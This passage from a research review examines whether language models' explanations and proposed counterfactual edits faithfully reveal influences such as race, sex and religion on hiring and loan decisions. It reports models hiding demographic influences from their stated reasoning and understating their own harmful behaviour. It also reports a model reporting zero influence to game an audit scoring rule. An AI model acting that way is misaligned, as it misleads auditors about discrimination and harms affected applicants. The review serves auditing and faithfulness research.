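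$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The second score is the factor's claimed influence, the share of explanations that imply the factor affected the answer. For sex in the nurse example, this share is 0. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two scores across all the question's factors. A correlation of 1 means the explanations cite factors in proportion to their influence, and a negative correlation means they tend to cite the less influential ones.

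The researchers applied this measure to 30 questions from a test of social bias. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent or answer that this cannot be determined.

| Detail in the question | GPT-3.5, true influence | GPT-3.5, claimed influence | GPT-4o, true influence | GPT-4o, claimed influence |
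|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had little effect on its decisions, and never mentioned their wealth, which had the largest effect. Its faithfulness score was −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations correctly cited the most influential detail, but they almost never mentioned wealth. A high overall score can therefore hide the omission an auditor most needs to find.

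GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be settled, and its explanations cited the ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had made the model more cautious, probably because developers train models to avoid harmful answers about social groups. A screening model might also treat an application differently because it mentions a disability or a religion, but give another reason.

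Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide, overlapping margins of error. The questions came from a test that earlier researchers had designed to provoke misleading explanations, so these scores may not be typical. Matton and colleagues also told the models to avoid stereotypes, but this did not make the explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so.

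### Hiring models that had instructions not to discriminate

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models name race and sex when these affect their hiring decisions. They gave models IT workers' real résumés, changed the names to signal race and sex, and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt.

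When the prompt also described Meta as the employer, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points if they could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in that last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

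The researchers then examined the models' reasoning in the settings where it accompanied a significant gap. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no justification that mentioned race or sex. In another setting, Claude Sonnet 4 used its built-in reasoning and selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, but its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases.

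The instructions may partly explain the omission, because they prohibited the models from considering race or sex. But the hiring tools made by Eightfold and Employ use similar instructions, so models used in real hiring may fail to name these characteristics just as often.

Leaving out names would not have solved the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details and added membership of a college's alumni network to the résumés. Open models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals prestige and region, so the researchers tested whether the models were responding to race. They identified patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White people in a separate set of invented cases, then neutralised those patterns while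 the models processed the résumés, which shrank the gap. An auditor who can only send text to a model cannot run this check.

### Searching for factors that models leave out

Karvonen and Marks had to choose which characteristics to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice. They tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The models screened 1,336 résumés, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications, writing out their reasoning each time.

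The search begins with OpenAI's o3, which reads 30 applications for each task, without seeing the tested model's answers, and lists factors that might sway a biased person. For each factor, GPT-4.1 mini writes two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. GPT-5.2 checks the pairs for other differences, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed factors.

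Next, the software drops factors that the tested model discusses openly. It first removes any factor the model cites in more than 30% of its decisions on the original applications. For the remaining factors, the model decides on both versions of each application, starting with about 200 applications and adding more in stages. For the discordant pairs, where the two decisions differ, GPT-5 mini judges whether the model's reasoning cites the factor as grounds for the decision. If it does in more than 30% of cases, the software drops that factor too.

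Finally, the software applies McNemar's test to the discordant pairs, with a correction for the number of factors tested. Arcuschin and colleagues call any factor that passes all these steps an unverbalized bias. They use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, fair or unfair.

Religion was one factor in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. In one pair of applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation differed. The model rejected one version because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other after reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the pairs where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

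That 12.4% probably overstates how much the model left out, because each version got only one response and the model's settings allowed random variation. The gap and the reported significance level imply that roughly 350 pairs received different decisions, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 favouring the majority one. If the 130 were random flips, about 130 of the 220 would probably be random too, and religion would have decided only about 90 cases. In the others, the model would have been right not to cite religion. Rerunning each version several times would help separate the random flips from the cases that religion decided.

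In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 screened a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected it, and its response called the income exceptionally high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved it, and its response called the same income strong. Ethnicity shifted this model's approvals by 6.0 points, and 1.7% of its responses in discordant pairs mentioned ethnicity. If an auditor asked the model for an edit that would reverse the rejection, it might well lower the income or change the job, which would fit its stated reasoning but leave out the applicant's ethnicity.

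Every reported effect of sex favoured women, and every reported effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The search also found factors that the researchers had not set out to test. QwQ-32B chose Spanish-speaking applicants for interviews 4.0 percentage points more often, although the job didn't require Spanish, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language.

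Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state. GPT-5 mini agreed with human readers in 84 of 100 cases on whether a response cited a factor. It erred more often by seeing a citation where the readers saw none, so the search may have missed some hidden influences.

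### Factors that models cite openly

The search is designed to find omissions, so its list of hidden factors is weak evidence of how often models disclose what influences them. Many cells in the published tables are labeled "verb." (for "verbalized"), meaning that the model cited the factor too often for it to count as hidden. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited religious affiliation in lending, but all six other models have this label for that factor.

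Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, as the paper's overall count does, the search covered 1,926 combinations of model and factor and reported 49 as hidden influences. In 1,554 combinations (81%), the model cited the factor too often for it to count as hidden. In the other 323, the effect was not significant, or the search stopped early because significance was unlikely.

But citing a factor does not prove that it changed any decisions. The captions describe the "verb." cells as significant, while an appendix shows that the software had dropped 875 of the 1,554 based on the original applications, before testing any altered versions. Many of the cited factors were ordinary criteria, such as seniority or experience with technology, which a model has no reason to leave out.

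A comparison of two related models on loan decisions gives better evidence of disclosure. Of the 107 factors that significantly affected Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's decisions, the model cited 104 often enough for the software to exclude them. QwQ-32B, which its developers had trained further to reason, cited 96 of 99 that often. Another table in the paper gives 71 instead of 96, but even that would mean QwQ-32B cited about 96% of the influential factors. The three exceptions for each model included race or ethnicity, so a high overall rate of disclosure offers little reassurance about protected characteristics.

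Whether a model cites a factor can also depend on the task. Good English influenced some models' loan decisions without appearing much in their reasoning. In a follow-up test on hiring, it raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it in 79% of responses.

Even on a single task, the search could class the same characteristic as a hidden influence in one test and as one that the model cited in another. It tested the effect of sex on hiring in six slightly different ways, for example by changing pronouns, first names or explicit labels. For Claude Sonnet 4, it classed sex as hidden in four of these tests and as cited in the other two.

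Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics far more than the other models. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related factor in 6% of its original responses, while Grok cited it in 67.5%. In one response, Grok noted that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted apparent minority status in an applicant's favour, while in lending it sometimes called demographics irrelevant. The researchers count such a dismissal as a citation, even though a model could call a factor irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

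### Explanations that help an observer predict decisions

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's decision in a similar case. If a model's stated reason for rejecting Reyes is the gap in employment, an observer can predict that it would interview an applicant with the same record and no gap. If the model rejects that applicant too, the explanation was misleading.

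The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who quit, and the rest were moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. In the real data, the two cases in a pair differed in one or two details. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the tested model's explanation and once with it.

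The measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations remove:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. In 1,000 predictions, they would have made 275 errors without the explanations and about 180 with them. The explanations therefore removed about 95 of the 275 errors:

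$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347$$

The score is a net figure, since an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A score of 0% would mean that the explanations did not help, and 100% that they made every prediction correct. The scores ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B.

No explanation could have removed every error, because some models answer the same question differently from run to run. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%, while the model's explanations reached 35.6%.

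*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that people, too, were better at predicting GPT-4's answers to variations on general-knowledge questions after reading its explanations. In both papers, model observers that already predicted well gained less from the explanations than weaker ones did.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also counted explanations they call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after seeing them. The rate ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The definition does not require the observers to have been right before they saw the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

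In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Explanations removed 6% of the observers' errors on these moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset.

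To see whether protected characteristics made explanations more misleading in general, the researchers calculated a relative risk for each detail:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{share of highly misleading explanations when the detail changed}}{\text{share when it did not change}}$$

A value of 1 means changing the detail did not affect the rate. On the income task, where models predicted from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, the values for sex, race and age were all about 1. Education had the highest value, which the paper gives as 1.4 in one place and 1.6 in another. Mayne, Kang and colleagues concluded that the misleading explanations mostly reflected the difficulty of describing how a model uses relevant details, rather than an attempt to hide social bias.

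However, the result for sex and race would look the same if these characteristics had hardly affected the models' answers, because the explanations would then have had little to leave out. On the income data, the details that most often changed an answer also tended to have the higher relative risks. Arcuschin and colleagues examined only cases where the factor had a measurable effect, so their findings do not contradict this result. An explanation can accurately describe how a model weighs education and occupation, and considerably improve an observer's predictions, while omitting a small preference for one sex.

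### From explanations to requested edits

None of these results directly measures how a self-audit would perform, because the models were explaining their decisions, not proposing the smallest change that would reverse them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns medical uses of language models, argues that the two tasks test different abilities. A faithful explanation cites facts that support the current answer, while a valid counterfactual requires knowing what would change that answer, so a model may do one task well and the other poorly.

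Models might name protected characteristics more often when asked for an edit than in their reasoning, because the request prompts them to consider changes they had not mentioned. They might instead name these characteristics less often, since changing an applicant's race is not useful advice and developers train models to be careful when discussing race. Even an accurate answer could omit race if a small change in experience would also have reversed the decision.

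Literature searches up to early December 2026 found no study that measures how often requested edits name a protected characteristic known to have influenced the decision. Studies of requested edits measured whether the edits worked and how large they were. In the loan and medical cases that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used, for instance, every applicant had the same age, race and sex.

Researchers could run the missing test by starting with applications where changing the applicant's race or sex reliably reverses the model's decision over repeated runs. They would give the model the rejected version, ask for an edit that would reverse the decision, and count how often the edit changed that characteristic. They would also need to include applications where the characteristic made no difference, because otherwise a model that named race every time would get a perfect score.

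The closest existing work is *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026). They asked five models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to rate from 0 to 1 how much each factor had influenced an answer. They then replaced or removed each factor three times and measured its influence by how often the answer changed. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the rated and measured influence, so 1 is perfect.

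On questions about social groups, the models' ratings scored 0.709 on average. Rating every factor 0.5 would have been more accurate, scoring at least 0.75, because no rating could have been wrong by more than 0.5. On school arithmetic problems, where the factors were the numbers in the problem, the models scored 0.965.

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in cases where an auditor can check only some of the factors. It seems sensible to check those that the model rates as important. But three trials measure a factor's influence only roughly, so even an accurate rating will usually look somewhat wrong. If a model loses points for every apparent error, it can avoid the loss by rating everything 0, which leaves the auditor with nothing to check.

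When shown the expected reward for each choice, real models overwhelmingly chose to report no influences under this rule. They did this much less often when they had to work out the best strategy themselves, so current models may seldom exploit the rule unprompted. The remedy was to choose some of the factors to check regardless of the model's ratings. In a simulation with an agent that always maximised its score, using 10% of the checks this way raised the share of truthful reports to about 98%.

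An auditor who tests only the edits that a model proposes won't test any characteristic the model doesn't name, and so could miss one that affects decisions. The auditor can reduce this risk by also changing the signals of race, sex, age and disability in a sample of applications, whatever edits the model proposes.

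## Whether a model can predict its own decision on a changed application

To propose an edit that works, a model has to predict its own answer to an application it has not yet judged. For the edit to be minimal, the model must also correctly predict that no smaller change would work. In 2025, models that could measure the size of a change almost perfectly still proposed minimal edits that usually failed, which suggests that the difficulty is in predicting their own answers.

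Ordinary training gives a model little practice at predicting its own decision on a changed application. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-CTRL* that developers mostly train models to respond well to one prompt at a time. A model decides on a résumé in one context and describes in another how it would decide, but ordinary training never compares the decision with the description. Someone who rates a proposed edit can see that it sounds sensible, but has no reason to run the altered résumé through the model and check whether the decision changes as predicted.

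In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predict their own answers without special training. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as whether a number it gave would be even or whether it would pick the option that makes more money. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing its most common answer.

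### Deciding as if race and sex were unknown

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested self-prediction on decisions much like screening. They used DiscrimEval, the same set of 70 invented cases that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used, but dropped five as flawed. In two of those five, the person would want the answer to be no, as when the question is whether to suspend an account permanently. The remaining 65 ask for a yes or no on decisions such as granting a loan, a promotion or a scholarship.

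The researchers wrote each scenario in eight versions, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, which made 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and sex and called the person "they", to show what the model decides when it actually lacks that information. They tested GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024.

They measured each answer in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, here the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no:

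$$\text{logit} = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

The value is 0 when both answers are equally likely, about 2.2 when the probability of a yes is 90%, and about −2.2 when it is 10%. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7. The table shows the average absolute difference in logits between a model's answer when the prompt stated race and sex and its answer when the prompt omitted them.

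| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy, with the original still in view | 3.81 | 7.25 |

With no special instruction, the details moved GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 logits, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. That would turn a 50% chance of a yes into 98% or 2%. But a 99.9% chance would stay above 95% even with the odds divided by 47, so a large shift doesn't always change the decision.

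When the researchers asked the models what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and sex, the answers moved much further from the models' blind decisions. For GPT-4.1, the distance rose to 9.24 logits, a factor of about 10,000 in the odds. This instruction is the closest to a self-audit because it asks directly for a decision on a different version of the application.

The same instructions partly reduced the gaps between groups, though both models still favoured Black people under the first three. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model's answer is 1 logit when blind, 3 for a Black applicant and 2 for a White one. The gap is 1, and the average distance from the blind answer is 1.5. If an instruction raises both applicants' answers to 8, the gap disappears but the distance grows to 7. A correspondence audit would show an improvement, even though the model had become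 much worse at reproducing its blind decision.

Some of the added distance probably comes from the wording of the instructions, several of which made the models more likely to answer yes in general. In a few cases the models overcorrected. On the scholarship scenario, for example, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked to decide as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

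Even with a redacted copy of the scenario in the conversation, GPT-4.1 could not answer as though the original were absent. The researchers inserted a version without race or sex, as if the model had rewritten it, and told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the model's answers were still 7.25 logits from its blind answers. This is another reason to test edits in a fresh run.

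### Letting a model question a copy of itself

A language model can come close to finding out what it would have decided without knowing an applicant's race, because software can start a new copy that has never seen it. People can't do this, since they can't forget the race once they know it. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt the model chooses to a fresh copy and returns the reply. They call this self-calling.

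The models could call a copy of themselves but often didn't. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and sex, GPT-4.1 called its copy in 35% of responses and Qwen in 8%. When told to ignore these details, GPT-4.1 called its copy in 24% of responses and Qwen in 30%. When told only not to discriminate, the models almost never called their copies.

The prompts the models sent were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or sex outright, but it kept words such as "she" in 18% of its calls under one instruction and 33% under the other. Qwen kept such words in 65% and 78% of its calls. Sometimes a model sent the facts of the case but left out the question.

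To test whether models accept a blind answer, the researchers wrote correctly redacted calls to a copy of each model and showed the model the copy's yes or no. Both models overwhelmingly deferred to it. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than they had been with no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any group.

The models deferred to their copies somewhat less in a companion test, in which they had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else. The copy did not know which side was the user's. Qwen followed its copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user. Even if "knowingly" is the wrong word, an auditor could use the log of calls to find where a model overruled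 its copy.

Self-calling gives the changed application to a copy of the model and records its decision, instead of asking the model to predict that decision. But the copy still receives any information that nobody removed, which may include a proxy for the removed details, such as Marta Reyes's parental leave.

### The dispute over inside knowledge

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognize without observing their own behaviour. If a model has similar access to its own decisions, its proposed edits contain information that no outside observer could supply from the same evidence. Otherwise, an auditor could just as well ask a different model which edits would have reversed the decision.

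Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations beat those of other models, which suggests that a model has some advantage in predicting itself. The best-known evidence for this comes from Binder and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted Llama's behaviour on new tasks. Llama was correct 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, was correct 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

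After teaching GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, they also changed that behaviour by training it to imitate 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no further practice at self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained to explain themselves. The training examples stayed fixed while the models' behaviour drifted, and the models' explanations matched their current behaviour better than the examples did.

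Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own answer by simulation, working out the answer internally and then reading off the property. That would explain why the models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. A one-word screening decision might be short enough to simulate, but a decision that follows a page of reasoning might not be.

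One of their negative results is closer to a self-audit. They trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. Llama predicted its own changes of answer with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage over another model in predicting whether its answer would change.

A model can also appear to have inside knowledge of itself when it is using visible clues. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI and Google models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature (randomness) setting was high or low. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. Similarly, a model auditing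 itself might propose removing Reyes's parental leave because people generally expect employers to penalise it, rather than because the model itself had penalised it.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, researchers derived labels from a model's internal activity as it read short moral scenarios, and the model then learned from examples to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the words did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, so the model may not have needed any knowledge of its own internal activity. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

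In the other, models had to detect whether someone had tampered with their internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering when the researchers had only used a prompt to push the models towards the same concept. The models may have noticed that something was unusual without being able to tell what.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and the model must represent those states as states, not merely be affected by them. They accept that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with the first condition but say that simulation would not satisfy the second. An auditor can ignore the second condition, because an accurate forecast is useful however the model makes it.

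*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) is more damaging to the case for self-audits, because it asked models about edits to prompts. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, then changed the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code would do. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

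They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had moved it by 15 points or less. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer these questions about themselves. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a different source and on hints planted in prompts, which the training had not targeted.

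But the gains did not depend on a model's inside knowledge of itself. On the held-out edits, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues mention one contrary result, from Li and colleagues in 2026, who found an advantage for self-prediction when the edit removed a hint.

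Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour, even for broad tendencies such as whether they would give in to pressure or misuse a tool. A model's answers about how capable AI agents behave in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least as well. The one consistent effect of asking in the second person was that models understated their harmful behaviour. If the same holds for hiring, a model asked about its own decisions will tend to name fewer discriminatory criteria than one asked how such systems generally decide.

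*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, cites results for and against privileged access and concludes that it is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The best evidence for it comes from models with extensive training on short answers, and the tests that most resemble a self-audit mostly show no advantage. The edits can still be useful, because an auditor can test an edit whatever its origin. Kalyvas and colleagues treat the edits as evidence of what a model relies on, though not as a direct view of its reasoning.

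### Reporting randomly chosen decision weights

A model could describe its criteria accurately by common sense alone if it decided as most people would. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed that possibility by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher score:

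$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and $\omega_i$ is the attribute's weight. Suppose only two attributes differ, with a weight of 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44. Macbeth prefers the first flat, although a lower ceiling would have raised its score.

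The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned, which closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

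The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since a character was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The versions without the extra training reported weights that were almost uncorrelated with the learned ones (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation. So training a model to decide in a certain way can also enable it to roughly describe how it decides.

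The experiment does not show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues say that learning to make the choices may have also taught the models a matching description. They did not test whether another model trained on the same choices could report the weights equally well, a comparison that would reveal any privileged access.

A correlation of 0.5 is also too weak to find minimal edits. The reported weights account for only about a quarter of the variation in the real ones, so a model that relied on them would often get wrong how much a change would matter, and sometimes whether it would help or hurt. Reports about race or sex might be less accurate still, because the experiment used weights for things like ceiling height, which nothing would lead a model to conceal.

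Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the true weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also got better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled. When they made choices for 100 new characters without instilled preferences, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging for audits of a screening model, whose preferences nobody chose deliberately, but the new task was still to compare two options on five listed attributes.

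### Training models to explain their decisions

The true weights behind a real model's decisions are rarely available. Three projects from 2026 instead reward explanations that match the model's own behaviour.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes training that rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In most of the experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the changed question leaves it out. The reasoning should attribute the answer to the cue if the cue changed it, and not otherwise. Because the model is still free to follow the cue, the training rewards disclosure rather than better judgment.

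They scored the second model on how well it detected the cue's influence:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

A model that always reported following the cue would score 0, because the second model would correctly identify none of the uninfluenced answers. Training raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions by about 35 points. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

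The training carried over to cues the model had not seen. In a test with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it also carried over to three other sets of questions, where the score rose by 28 to 47 points. It did not carry over well to cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. After training on such cues, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%. A career gap can also count against an applicant, although it is not much like such a note. Prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points when the changes to the question were more varied than removing a planted cue, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two kinds of change.

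Pres and colleagues reward a model when its general description of its behaviour agrees with what it does in a separate context. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 biased coins, then asked it how often each coin came up heads. The reward was higher when the stated bias made the model's own sequence of flips more probable. On ten coins held out from this training, the fit between stated and actual biases rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. Training on the true biases gave 0.62, so rewarding agreement with the model's own behaviour worked about as well.

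The researchers then applied the method to rules about which requests the model refuses. A panel of AI judges scored whether each response followed the rule the model had stated. The researchers also had Google's Gemini read the rules and write new requests that the model should refuse if the rules were accurate. The model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after. It still complied with 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. The judges' scores also improved on hate speech and vulnerable audiences, two categories of request held out of training.

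Without safeguards, the model tended to give rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour. A screening model could similarly say that it chooses the most qualified candidate. Pres and colleagues therefore required the model to state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also warn that the training may miss rare behaviours. A preference that changes one decision in fifty would hardly affect the reward, even if it was unlawful.

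The method can also work in reverse, changing the model's behaviour to fit its stated rule. In a standard test, this cut the model's compliance rate on harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. An employer might prefer this approach, since a screening model whose stated rule is to disregard parental leave would learn to do so. But the rules did not become more useful for predicting the model's responses.

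In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use the reward closest to what a self-audit needs. They insert a word or an opinion into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The reward is 1 if the model's explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and judges that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now answers that Jordan wanted the credit, its explanation should mention "secretly".

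The researchers measured success by the correlation, across many questions, between an insertion's influence on the model's answer and the model's mention of it. With inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. With inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer, they report 0.66 and 0.61. The same two figures appear in the paper for a different kind of training, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also report correlations of up to 0.69 on question sets not used in training.

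The other kind of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They learned to do this fairly well, but when explaining a decision in their own words, they often still wrote that the insertion had no effect. Because a self-audit depends on open answers, it may miss an influence that the model could identify if asked about it directly.

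Before training, Cheah and colleagues listed which insertions were influential, and they did not update the list even though training can change a model's decisions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from decisions that changed to match the old list. They also balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer. Changing an applicant's name reverses few screening decisions, so false confessions could easily outnumber true ones in screening.

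The disclosure barely extended to other kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama's correlation for inserted opinions was 0.18. Training on opinions did not improve disclosure for words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A model that has learned to disclose the influence of a teacher's opinion may still not disclose the influence of an applicant's race.

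## An audit in which the model proposes edits and separate runs test them

A model's proposed edits are easy to obtain, but they often don't show what influenced its decisions. An auditor can still use them as hypotheses to test. In a combined audit, the screening model proposes edits, fresh runs show which of them change the decision, and matched applications from a separate sample show whether the criterion behind an edit affects decisions on other applications. Researchers have tried the parts of this design separately, but nobody appears to have combined them.

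### Keeping the system fixed

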